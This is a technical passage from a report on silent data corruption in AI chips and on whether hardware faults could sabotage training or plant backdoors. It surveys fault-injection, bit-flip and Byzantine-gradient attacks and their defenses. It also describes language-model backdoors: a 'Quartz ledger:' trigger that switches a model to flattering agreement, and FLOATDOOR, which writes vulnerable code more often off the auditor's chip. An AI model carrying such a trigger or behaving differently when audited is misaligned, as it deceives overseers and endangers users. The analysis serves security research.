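The rounding errors described so far came from chips that worked as designed. Manufacturing defects that escape testing, or wear from months of heavy use, can also make a chip produce wrong results without signaling an error, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). Error-correcting codes protect most of a chip's memory, but they don't check the output of its multipliers. Developers of large models run into SDC regularly, and several groups have measured how it affects training.

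### How often it happens

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites the two best-known figures for how often silent data corruption (SDC) occurs in training. Google estimated that SDC occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta attributed six interruptions to SDC in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

Meta's count includes only corruption that interrupted the run, but the Chinese company ByteDance also looked for corruption that let the run continue. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cross-checked some of the calculations in ByteDance's training runs. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident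 about every eight days.

Every fault that the system confirmed recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after days. One GPU miscalculated a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. In 920,000 repeats, it produced three kinds of wrong answer: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs were in certain ranges.

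Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Burn-in tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of them, and 40% first failed after about a year of use. When the researchers replayed the calculation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state. At least six had loss spikes, but at different steps, which suggested faulty hardware because a software bug would usually cause spikes at the same step. Engineers tend to suspect software first and can lose weeks investigating it.

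The same study casts doubt on the reliability of a GPU's ordinary FP32 circuits, which several remedies described earlier use for sensitive sums. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that had failed at matrix multiplication. All four were correct in BF16 and FP16 on the tensor cores, but three were wrong in ordinary FP32. The researchers suggest that high-precision circuits are larger and so have more places for a fault to develop. A developer who uses FP32 as the trusted reference should therefore compute the reference on more than one chip.

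### How LLM-PRISM reproduced faults from the H100's design

Defective chips are rare, and nobody can choose where they fail, so most researchers cause errors on purpose (fault injection). They often flip random bits, but Tyagi and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, could start from the H100's circuit design. They simulated the circuit with a single point stuck at 0 or 1, one point at a time, and chose more points in circuits that take up more of the chip. They recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. For the training experiments, they used only the patterns that the chip's own checks had missed.

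Simulating a whole training run at this level of detail would take far too long. Tyagi and colleagues instead modified the training software so that one of 16 real H100s reproduced the recorded patterns. The fault rate, between 0.001 and 1, was the probability that the fault struck in a given step. Each time it struck, the program chose a layer and a block of numbers at random. It also chose one of three calculations: the layer's forward output, the gradient passed to the layer below, or the gradient for the layer's weights.

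The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They completed 7,664 training runs with faults, which took about 11,500 hours of computing, and sorted the results into four outcomes. Some of these outcomes involve NaN ("not a number"), the code a chip returns for an undefined result.

| Outcome | What the loss curve shows | What happens during training |
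|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Isolated spikes, then a return to normal | Occasional NaNs, after which the software skips an update |
| Spike and degrade | Spikes, then a lasting rise | So many skipped updates that learning stalls |
| Silent degradation | No spikes, but a final loss that is too high | Frequent errors that stay finite and distort the updates |
| Gradual drift | Almost no difference from a healthy run | Small errors, mostly in the backward pass, that move the weights |

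Silent degradation and gradual drift would suit a patient saboteur best. Tyagi and colleagues describe the errors behind gradual drift as systematic because the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. However, experiments on real faulty machines show that random errors can cause that too.

### Most runs survived

Between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the number format and model size, ended within 1% of the fault-free perplexity of 28.54. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 3.352 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 28.5. Tyagi and colleagues chose 1% as the limit because healthy runs differed by up to that much. The table shows the results for the smaller model, and its first column of percentages can be calculated from the other two.

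| Format | Within 1% of baseline | Finished, but more than 1% off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

In FP8, a fault either did almost nothing or ended the run, and no run degraded silently or drifted gradually. FP16 runs crashed least often but left the most damaged models. Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its finished models varied least in quality, although its runs crashed most often.

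They attribute the pattern to range, arguing that a format with a narrower range overflows to NaN sooner, so faults end the run instead of leaving a damaged model. That may be true of FP8, but it doesn't explain BF16, which has a far wider range than FP16 and still crashed more often.

Faults that struck in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity in any format, but damage appeared from 5% upward. When the fault struck in every step, the median FP16 run still ended at a perplexity of 28.58, practically the same as without faults. The worst 5% of those runs ended at about 192 or higher, even though they completed training without crashing. Faults that began early in training did more harm than faults that began late.

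Some models were damaged even though their perplexity was close to the baseline, so the problem would not have been clear from the loss curve alone. Tyagi and colleagues gave the larger model two language tests, one on filling in missing words in children's books and one on identifying what pronouns refer to. Models from the "spike and recover" and "gradual drift" groups scored measurably lower than fault-free ones.

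### Errors in the weights' gradients did the least harm

Faults in the weights' gradients hardly changed the final perplexity, while faults in the other two calculations caused crash rates of around 60% at the same fault rates. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the small effect of weight-gradient faults to Adam's running average, which smooths a bad gradient over many steps, and to averaging across 16 GPUs, which divides one GPU's error by 16. They argue that errors in the other two calculations are not diluted this way because they act before the GPUs exchange anything.

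The second reason is incomplete, because when each GPU trains on its own examples, a wrong activation also reaches the other GPUs only through the gradients, which the cluster averages. A more likely difference is that one wrong activation can distort the gradients of many weights in many layers, while an error in a weight's gradient affects only that weight. Averaging also can't remove an infinity or a NaN, because dividing either by 16 leaves it unchanged.

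### What a check for NaNs misses

Training software commonly checks whether the loss has become infinite or NaN. If it has, the software skips the update and halves the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. In FP16, this turned many crashes into brief spikes. The check also reduced the number of models that finished with high perplexity, but some still had perplexities up to about 600% above the baseline in FP16 and up to about 400% above it in BF16.

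*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why so many errors get past the check. It simulated faults in a data center GPU down to individual logic gates. Only 1.01% of some 600 million corrupted values were infinite or NaN. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. An ordinary-looking number can still lead to a NaN later, so the check catches more than 1% of faults, but it misses errors that stay finite.

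Skipping the affected steps may not save a run either. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained a large model on a faulty machine that produced NaNs. They skipped every step in which a NaN appeared, but training still diverged after about 1,500 steps because the machine also produced huge finite gradients.

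Tung and colleagues also found that fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors changed just one bit, whereas *LLM-PRISM* gave single-bit flips extra weight. Its percentages depend on that weighting, the small models and the single faulty GPU, so they are a better guide to what can happen than to how often it would happen in a large run.

### Training on real faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real hardware faults rather than simulated ones. They borrowed 15 machines, each with several AI chips, that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The software fixed the order of every calculation, so healthy machines produced identical results and any difference had to come from a hardware fault.

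In one experiment on individual parts of the network, three of the machines made no errors, while the worst got nearly 3% of the numbers wrong in the forward pass of attention. Some wrong numbers were off by a factor of more than a hundred. Yet the effect on the whole gradient was small, with an error of at most 5.1% of the gradient's size at any step on any machine.

When Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch on each faulty machine, its loss curve nearly matched that of a model trained on a healthy machine, but its weights drifted away from the healthy model's. Most machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. One machine made no error until about step 450, and then its weights diverged quickly. The researchers conclude that the errors mainly trigger the drift, because training itself drives two runs apart once they differ at all. A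 growing distance between the weights is therefore poor evidence of a constant bias, including in *LLM-PRISM*.

It is also poor evidence of harm. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on question-answering tasks. The models trained on faulty machines answered up to 42% of one set of math questions differently from the model trained on a healthy machine, but their accuracy was similar. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 57% of the answers.

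On a reading task, the healthy model answered 90.8% of questions correctly, while the model from one faulty machine answered none correctly. Its loss had spiked near the end of fine-tuning. Two other machines had spikes midway through the same task, but their models had enough training left to recover. The damage from a single burst of errors can therefore depend on its timing. Unlike a random defect, a trojan might let its designer influence that timing.

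### Unstable training makes faults worse

To find out why the same faults were harmless in one run and ruinous in another, Pei and colleagues varied the training settings on 12 faulty machines. The table shows some of their results for models trained from scratch for 5,000 steps. The third column gives the share of v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, that Adam keeps at each step.

| Setting | Learning rate | Share of v kept | Worst final loss compared with a healthy machine | Machines more than 0.5% worse |
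|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.0005 | 95% | +0.17% | 0 of 12 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.005 | 95% | one run diverged | 5 of 12 |
| Longer memory in Adam | 0.0005 | 99.9% | +3.08% | 6 of 12 |

With the default settings, hardware that had failed a cloud provider's tests produced models about as good as those from healthy hardware. The faults became harmful under settings that also made the healthy machine's loss spike more often. The result for v agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary rounding errors hurt Adam more when it keeps a larger share of the old v.

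Training was most vulnerable early on. At the higher learning rate, Pei and colleagues also started from a healthy model already trained for 2,000 steps, and the worst faulty machine then ended only 0.05% above the healthy machine. *LLM-PRISM* found the same pattern with simulated faults.

A developer who raises the learning rate to save time would be more vulnerable to sabotaged arithmetic, and would also have more reason to blame the training settings when the loss spikes.

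### Which bits matter

Researchers can observe the effects of faults in real faulty machines, but they can't choose the faults. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications on a single Nvidia L40S. They first trained a 60-million-parameter language model in BF16 for 1,000 steps, injecting faults in about one step in ten.

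Only flips in the five highest exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flipping the sign bit or any of the seven fraction bits left the final loss within the normal range of about 4.30, and so did flipping any of the three lowest exponent bits, which changes a number by a factor of 2, 4 or 16. Flipping either of the next two changes it by a factor of 256 or 65,536, and this raised the loss. Flips in the top three led to NaNs.

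Flipping the top bits is so destructive because most numbers in training are small. In BF16, the highest exponent bit of any number below 2 is 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. A gradient of 0.001 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁵. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of the same gradient changes it by less than 1%.

In Tung and colleagues' simulation, faults changed fraction bits more often than exponent bits, apparently because the exponent circuits are simpler. Many hardware errors therefore affect the bits that mattered least in this experiment, which may help explain why so many runs on faulty hardware end normally.

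Altenbernd and colleagues then varied how often a damaging flip occurred. Without faults, the final loss was 4.30.

| Faulty steps | Final loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers injected a fault lasting one to five steps about once every 100 steps. The final loss rose by 0.08 to 0.12. Judging by the healthy runs, this set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. An attacker who wanted only to waste a rival's computing budget could do so by causing faults in a small share of steps.

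### How one bad chip can cancel everyone's work

Large runs usually limit the size of each update with gradient clipping. If the gradient's overall size G exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies every entry by τ/G. Altenbernd and colleagues noticed that if one wrong number makes G infinite, the multiplier becomes τ/∞ = 0, so the finite entries all become zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. Adam still moves the weights, but only in the direction of its older gradients.

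Without clipping, a huge gradient can do more damage. Adam squares the gradient when it updates v, and the square can overflow to infinity. Because Adam divides each update by √v, the affected weights then stop moving. In one of the experiments, this halted training completely.

In a cluster, the infinity would remain after the averaging step, so a single chip could cancel the work of thousands in that step. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this risk but did not test it, since they used one GPU. Infinite errors are an important exception to the rule that a bigger cluster dilutes independent errors. But they would be easy to notice, because software can check whether G is finite.

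### Faults in attention that barely show

Large jumps in the loss and lasting damage can each occur without the other. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, with 135 million and 124 million parameters, and corrupted the output of one part of the network at a time. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers on one GPU. They measured jumps by the highest loss during the run and lasting damage by the loss at the end, comparing both with those of repeated healthy runs.

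In the forward pass, faults in the values and in the layers outside attention caused the largest jumps in the loss, which then mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The same pattern held with a different layer, a tenth of the fault rate or a smaller share of corrupted numbers.

These errors are hard to detect in attention because its output is always an average of the values. A wrong query changes which tokens count most in that average, so the network learns from the wrong mixture of tokens. But the output still has a normal size, so the loss and a check for unusually large numbers would both reveal little. Xia and colleagues recommend computing the queries and keys twice because they consider these faults so hard to see from outside. The effects are "lasting" only in a limited sense, since the runs continued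 for only about 800 to 950 steps after the faults began.

In the backward pass, the location made much less difference. The damage depended mainly on the size of the gradients, since small gradients have more exponent bits at 0, and flipping those bits makes them larger. To test this, the researchers trained a version of Llama with about a billion parameters and corrupted only ten numbers at a time, which raised the final loss by 0.017. When they multiplied all gradients by 32,768 during the backward pass and divided by the same number before the update, the loss rose by only 0.0003. The larger gradients had more exponent bits at 1, so more of the flips made them smaller instead of enormous.

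The studies disagree about how much harm faults in the forward pass do. Altenbernd and colleagues found it fairly robust, while in *LLM-PRISM* forward faults were among the most likely to crash a run. The type of fault probably explains some of the difference. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one chosen bit in the inputs of a multiplication, whereas the fault patterns from the H100's design could corrupt whole patches or rows of its output. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that the harm also depends strongly on which forward calculation goes wrong.

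### Why last-bit errors ruined GPT-2 but not these models

In the FlashAttention case, rounding errors of at most half an ulp made GPT-2's training collapse. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped fraction bits, which changes a number by at least a whole ulp, and found no measurable effect. The two results are compatible because the errors in GPT-2 mostly had the same sign and accumulated over thousands of steps.

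Flipping a bit increases a number's size if the bit was 0 and decreases it if the bit was 1. In the low fraction bits both cases are about equally common, so the errors nearly cancel. Suppose each faulty step shifts one entry of the gradient by a small amount e. In a run of 1,000 steps with a fault in every tenth step, the roughly 100 shifts typically add up to only about 10e if their signs are random. An error that shifts the same entry by e in the same direction at every step adds up to 7,000e by step 7,000, which is roughly when GPT-2 collapsed. The real bias was less constant than this, but the comparison shows how little we can learn about it from a 1,000-step test with random signs.

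The effect of an error also depended on where in the network it occurred. FlashAttention's error accumulated in the parameters that produce the queries, and Xia and colleagues found that errors in the queries and keys last longest. Their experiments corrupted the forward pass, while FlashAttention's error entered through the backward pass. In both cases, the damage was barely visible in the early loss.

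### Errors of constant sign on every chip

A permanent hardware fault can also bias results in one direction. Suppose a defect fixes the last fraction bit of a multiplier's BF16 output at 1. The output is right when the correct bit is 1 and one ulp too large in magnitude when it is 0, so any error is away from zero. If both cases are equally common, the average error is half an ulp, as large as the bias from truncation.

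*LLM-PRISM* began with faults of this type but reproduced them in training as bit flips. Flipping the same last bit always causes an error of one ulp, up or down, and these errors average to about zero. The program also moved the fault to a random layer and block of numbers each time it occurred. That is reasonable for one damaged circuit, since the numbers passing through it keep changing, but it removes much of the regularity that lets small errors accumulate. A trojan in every multiplier of a chip would instead affect all layers in every step.

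The other experiments also provide little evidence about small errors with a constant direction. Altenbernd and colleagues and Xia and colleagues flipped bits, and the errors on real machines depended on their defects. Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing a widespread change when they altered a random 10% of the numbers in training by 1% or 10%. The loss at first differed by less than 5% from that of an unmodified run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. This suggests that training can tolerate many moderate errors. But these errors were proportional to the correct numbers, and theory predicts that errors of this type are the least harmful.

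None of these studies put the same fault into every chip of a cluster. *LLM-PRISM* had one faulty GPU among 16 and *TrainSDC* corrupted one GPU in each run, so averaging across GPUs diluted the errors in both. By the earlier formulas, a constant gradient bias on all 16 GPUs would overtake the random noise 256 times sooner than the same bias on one GPU. Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty machine, and Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, so no healthy machines diluted their errors. But they had no large cluster to average away the noise that can hide a small bias.

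The high survival rates therefore apply to scattered defects and to training runs that are short by current standards. They don't show that a model would survive a small error that every chip makes in the same direction for months. The failed FlashAttention runs, in which all the GPUs followed the same rounding rule, were the closest test so far, though an unintended one.

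## Planting a behavior through faults or altered gradients

None of the faulty chips in those experiments caused a model to learn a specific behavior, which planting a backdoor requires. Researchers have planted backdoors by causing faults during training and by falsifying the results that some machines in a cluster sent back. In both cases, the attackers had information about the training run that a rounding circuit never receives.

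### Teaching a network that silence means "8"

*FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In earlier laboratory work, a laser made a processor skip an instruction, so that ReLU returned 0 for any input. Breier and colleagues simulated this fault in software while training a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

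If the attacker's target was the digit 8, for example, the faults set some neurons in the first hidden layer to 0 for a random half of the training images of 8s. The network processed all other images normally. It learned to associate zeros in those neurons with an 8, and this association remained after the faults stopped. The attacker then needed only an image that made the same neurons output 0 for the network to classify it as an 8.

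Such images are easy to compute in a network this simple. The input to a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the condition for keeping the neuron silent is a linear inequality, and standard software can search for an image that satisfies all the inequalities. Breier and colleagues mostly started from small icons unrelated to digits, and the results looked like noisy versions of those icons.

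They trained 100 networks, covering each of the ten digits at ten different shares of faulted neurons, and tried 12 images on each. With 25 or more of the layer's 128 neurons faulted, 60% to 100% of the images produced the attacker's digit. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with 97.3% for a network without faults. In a small convolutional network, the usual type for images, 8 of 12 images worked with 20% of the neurons faulted and all 12 worked with 40%. With 60% or more faulted, no image satisfied all the conditions.

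As a control, they computed similar images for healthy networks. These networks often put many of the images in the same class too, but with low confidence, so the confident wrong answers came from the faults in training. The attacker had to watch the training images closely enough to inject faults only when an 8 came through, and later had to recover the weights of the faulted neurons. Retraining the network without faults removed the backdoor.

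### Flipping bits in intermediate results

Cai and colleagues reached a similar result in larger image networks by simulating memory faults. In each batch of 64 images, they altered the intermediate results for one image of the target class by flipping one bit in each channel (a grid of numbers that records one visual feature). They chose the bit carefully because flips in the fraction bits or the lowest exponent bits changed a number too little for the network to learn from, while flips near the top of the exponent ruined training.

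The attacker learned which input would set off the backdoor only after training. A search program tried black and white for each pixel in a small square covering less than 1% of the image, and kept whichever color raised the network's score for the target class.

On average across five combinations of network and dataset, the finished trigger worked 99.98% of the time and normal accuracy fell by 0.60 percentage points. The smallest network lost the most accuracy, 2.8 points. When Cai and colleagues ran the same search on a network trained without faults, it succeeded less than 25% of the time. The backdoor was still strong when the faults struck only a tenth of the batches.

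This attacker needed to run a program on the victim's machine and know part of the network's architecture, but did not need the training data. The attacker also had to alter the intermediate results of one particular class. Cai and colleagues assume the attacker can do this and do not show how.

### Larger networks and real memory faults

In *DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024), Breier and two of his *FooBaR* co-authors helped extend the attack to networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The team simulated faults that silenced a whole layer for 90% of the target class's training images. Because the inequalities become too hard to solve in large networks, they instead adjusted a photograph gradually until the layer was nearly silent. A penalty kept the picture close to the original, so a person would hardly notice the change. The table gives averages over three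 target classes.

| Network | Passes through the training data | Faulted layer | Attack success | Success with confidence above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | early | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| VGG-19 | 1 | middle | 46.0% | 37.1% |
| VGG-19 | 1 | deep | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | early | 13.9% | 13.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | middle | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | deep | 97.9% | 90.7% |
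| DenseNet-121 | 10 | deep | 88.9% | 0% |

The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of layer. It was low in early layers, possibly because they respond to edges and colors, which a picture can hardly lose and still look the same. In DenseNet-121 the attack usually produced the right class, but never with more than 10% confidence. In these runs, normal accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attacker needed the finished model's weights and code. Further training on 1,000 of the altered pictures, correctly labeled, cut the success rate on VGG-19 to about 5%.

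In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues moved from simulation to real memory chips. The victim downloads a public image model and fine-tunes it for a new task. The attacker first fine-tunes several private copies of the same model and looks for weight bits that, when flipped, plant a backdoor in every copy. The attacker then flips those bits in the victim's memory, repeating the flips at several points so that later training does not erase the backdoor. Between 11 and 49 flips over the whole run gave an average success rate of 97.8% and lowered normal accuracy by 0.1%.

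An attacker usually has to know which class the machine is processing, but *DeepVenom* does not require this because the attacker uses the private copies to predict what each flip will do. The attacker must know the starting model and the task, and have a small sample of similar data. The attack therefore doesn't work against a developer who trains a model from scratch, because no outsider can copy the random starting weights beforehand.

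All four attacks targeted image classifiers. In language models, researchers have planted backdoors by altering the training text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one such model, trained to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of its training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and instead reward agreeing with the user. The finished model answers normally unless someone types the phrase.

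A fairly small number of faults might be enough to plant a behavior, even in a large model. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a model in pretraining takes a nearly constant number of samples, whatever the model's size. But a poisoned text contains both the trigger and the desired response, whereas a fault only adds an odd pattern to the numbers, and the response has to come from the training data.

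### Hiding a shift inside the normal spread

When many machines train a model together, an attacker who controls some of them can send false results. Researchers call these machines Byzantine workers, and most early defenses against them discarded results far from the rest. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that a false result does not have to stand out.

Honest workers train on different data, so the values they report for a parameter scatter around an average μ with a typical spread σ. The corrupted workers all report μ + zσ, with z small enough that some honest values are even further from μ. A defense that removes outliers keeps the false values and may throw away honest ones. The attacker can estimate μ and σ from the corrupted workers' data. The first version of *A Little Is Enough*, which the figures here come from, shifts the workers' parameters after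 each round of training. The abstract of the published version describes the spread between their gradients.

One experiment by Baruch and colleagues resembles a shared hardware error. They shifted every parameter on every worker by the same multiple of σ and recorded the model's best accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

| Shift on all workers | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR10 |
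|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shared error smaller than the normal spread between workers thus halved accuracy on the harder task. But even the smallest of these shifts was half that spread, a ratio of bias to noise 500 times the one in the earlier rounding-trojan example, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much harm a realistic rounding bias would do.

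In the other tests, only a minority of the workers were corrupt. With 20% of the workers shifted by 1σ on CIFAR10, a model trained by plain averaging lost 28% of its accuracy. Models trained with defenses lost more. Trimmed mean, which averages only the values nearest the median, lost 45%. Krum, which adopts the parameters of the single worker closest to its neighbors, lost 66%, and Bulyan, which combines the two, lost 52%. Plain averaging lost the least accuracy because the honest workers diluted the shift.

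In the backdoor test, 12 of the 51 workers were corrupt. To plant the backdoor, they also trained on images with a bright square in one corner, labeled as the attacker's class, and kept each parameter within 0.2σ of its average.

| How the server combined results | Backdoor success, MNIST | Normal accuracy, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR10 | Normal accuracy, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9% | 96.0% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
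| Trimmed mean | 100% | 95.3% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 95.3% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

The backdoor mostly failed under plain averaging, which large AI runs normally use. But plain averaging isn't safe in general. When Baruch and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 1σ and gave the backdoor more weight, it worked against plain averaging every time on MNIST, and normal accuracy was still 95.6%.

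Spoiling the model took much less knowledge than planting the backdoor. The attacker needed only the average and spread of each parameter to spoil it, and pushed every parameter the same way. Planting the backdoor required the attacker to train on examples of the desired behavior after every round and calculate a separate shift for each parameter.

### Defenses that keep a history

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no defense can fully stop this kind of attack if it looks at each round separately. For losses with curvature of at least μ (here not the average), the remaining excess loss is at least of the order

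δσ²/μ,

where δ is the share of corrupted workers and σ² the variance of the honest gradients. More training does not reduce it.

Their remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its recent gradients. This shrinks the random differences between honest workers but leaves a constant shift as large as before. If the average covers about 100 steps, the honest spread falls to a tenth, so a shift of half the original spread becomes five times the new one. The server also limits how far any worker can pull the result from that of the previous round. In tests on CIFAR10 with 5 corrupt workers out of 25, the results came very close to those of training without an attack.

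*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) uses history in another way. Over T steps, a worker following the strategy of Baruch and colleagues drifts from the honest median in proportion to T, while honest workers drift only in proportion to √T. Bias and noise grow at these same rates in the earlier derivation. A server that tracks workers over enough steps will therefore identify the corrupt one.

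Both approaches work only if the same workers stay corrupt. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) demonstrated this weakness with three workers that took turns being corrupt. The running averages no longer identified the corrupt worker, and the error settled at a higher level under stronger attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) tests these defenses with the newer Muon optimizer.

A defense against altered gradients can also bias training. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier, with no attacker, on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter another, and so on. Rules that combined gradients using the median learned only the two most common digits and stopped at 75% accuracy. The median of a lopsided distribution differs from its average, so these rules biased the combined gradient.

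None of these defenses would stop an arithmetic trojan that makes the same error on every chip. They compare workers with each other and assume that most are honest and that the honest gradients are right on average. If the error shifts every worker's gradient in the same way, the median shifts too, and averaging over time only brings the gradients closer to the same wrong value. Karimireddy and colleagues also treat backdoors as a separate problem, which they do not address.

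### What the attackers had to know

| Attack | What it altered | What the attacker knew during training | What the attacker needed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FooBaR* | Outputs of some neurons in one layer | When an image of the target class came through | Some of the weights |
| Cai and colleagues (2022) | Intermediate results for one image per batch | The same, and part of the architecture | Answers from the finished model |
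| *DeepBaR* | All outputs of one layer | When an image of the target class came through | Weights and code |
| *DeepVenom* | 11 to 49 bits of the weights | The starting model, the task, some similar data and rough progress | Only the trigger computed in advance |
| *A Little Is Enough* (backdoor) | Parameters from 12 of 51 workers | The model, the task and the spread between workers | Only the trigger chosen in advance |

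The last column shows that in three of these attacks, the attacker did not need to know in advance which input would trigger the backdoor, because they could look for one in the finished model. This helps the designer of a trojan, but the second-to-last column shows the difficulty.

A short calculation shows why the timing of the faults matters so much. Take ten equally common classes and a fault that silences a layer completely, so that nothing about the image gets past it. The fault strikes a share p of the target class's images and a share q of every other class's. When the layer is silent, the network's best estimate of the probability that the image belongs to the target class is

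p/(p + 9q).

In *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR*, q was zero, so silence always indicated the target class. If the fault strikes all ten classes equally often, the estimated probability of the target is 10%, the same as guessing, however many faults there are. For that probability to exceed half, p has to be over nine times q. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. With 100,000 equally common tokens, p would have to be about 100,000 times q. Real tokens vary widely in frequency, so the required ratio would be lower for frequent ones, but the fault would still have to be closely tied to the desired answer.

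A rounding circuit cannot make that connection by itself, because it receives unlabeled numbers and, unlike fast16, cannot look up what the user is computing. Rounding also affects only the last digits, and Cai and colleagues avoided changes that small because they expected the network not to learn from them.

Timing is another obstacle, because engineers finish a chip's design long before anyone trains a particular model on it. Training from scratch also begins with random weights, so the role a neuron will play is not yet settled. A trojan that receives instructions after delivery, like the one in *Evil from Within*, would avoid part of this problem, but someone would still have to tell it which examples the chip was processing. A person with that much access to the training software would probably find it much easier to alter the training data instead.

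A constant rounding bias can move the weights even though it does not depend on the training examples, as the FlashAttention failures showed. To plant a chosen behavior this way, the designer would have to know which direction to move the weights in a model that does not exist yet.

### Small numerical differences as a signal

Two studies from 2026 complicate the argument that rounding errors are too small to control behavior. Both exploit slight differences between the results of untampered chips. In an example from Möller and colleagues, 10,000 equal terms that should sum to exactly 1 came to 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

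To make an image model's answer depend on the chip it runs on, the researchers adjusted the model's weights until a chosen image lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. They then reordered some weights or flipped a few of their bits, which changed the rounding, until two chips gave different answers for that image. Across five types of Nvidia GPU setup, this worked at least 94% of the time, except for one pair that computed identical results for one of the models. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The method works for only a few images at a time, and its success rate fell as the number of images grew from one to five.

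The chip a language model runs on can trigger a backdoor in the model, whatever the prompt. In *FLOATDOOR*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) added two small sets of trained weights to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The first amplifies the tiny difference between two platforms until it clearly identifies the platform, and the second makes the model's behavior depend on which platform it is. In their main demonstration, the model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of cases on an A100 and in 15.7% on an H200, which represented the chip a safety auditor might use. With only the first set of weights, the rate was 11.8%.

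So an error in the last digits can carry enough information to switch a behavior on, if someone has prepared the model to respond to it. The attackers in both studies controlled the model and did not alter the chips. The designer of an arithmetic trojan would control only the chips, and would need ordinary training to prepare the model.

Ordinary training tends to undo a backdoor that relies on numerical differences. Loose and colleagues had to freeze the first eight layers of their model, because any change to those weights could erase the difference they relied on. In the image models, only 0% to 6% of the backdoors still worked after a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the number format can also disable these backdoors. When Loose and colleagues ran a model entirely in FP32, the share of prompts on which it identified both platforms correctly fell from 100% to below 1%. Using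 FP32 does not in itself prevent backdoors, however. Möller and colleagues built working ones in that format, but only 10% to 25% of those survived a switch to mixed precision.

A trojan could produce a more regular difference than the accidental ones in these studies, and one that survives changes to the weights. But it would not supply the kind of training examples that Loose and colleagues used. They gave their model the same prompts with different answers for different platforms, so it could get both right only by using the differences in arithmetic. In a cluster of identical chips, every example goes through the same arithmetic, so the error can't help the model tell examples apart. Even if only some of the chips were tampered with, developers normally shuffle the data, so all the chips would receive the same mixture of examples and correct answers, and nothing in the data would train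 the model to behave differently on the tampered ones.

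## Loss spikes in large runs with no known tampering

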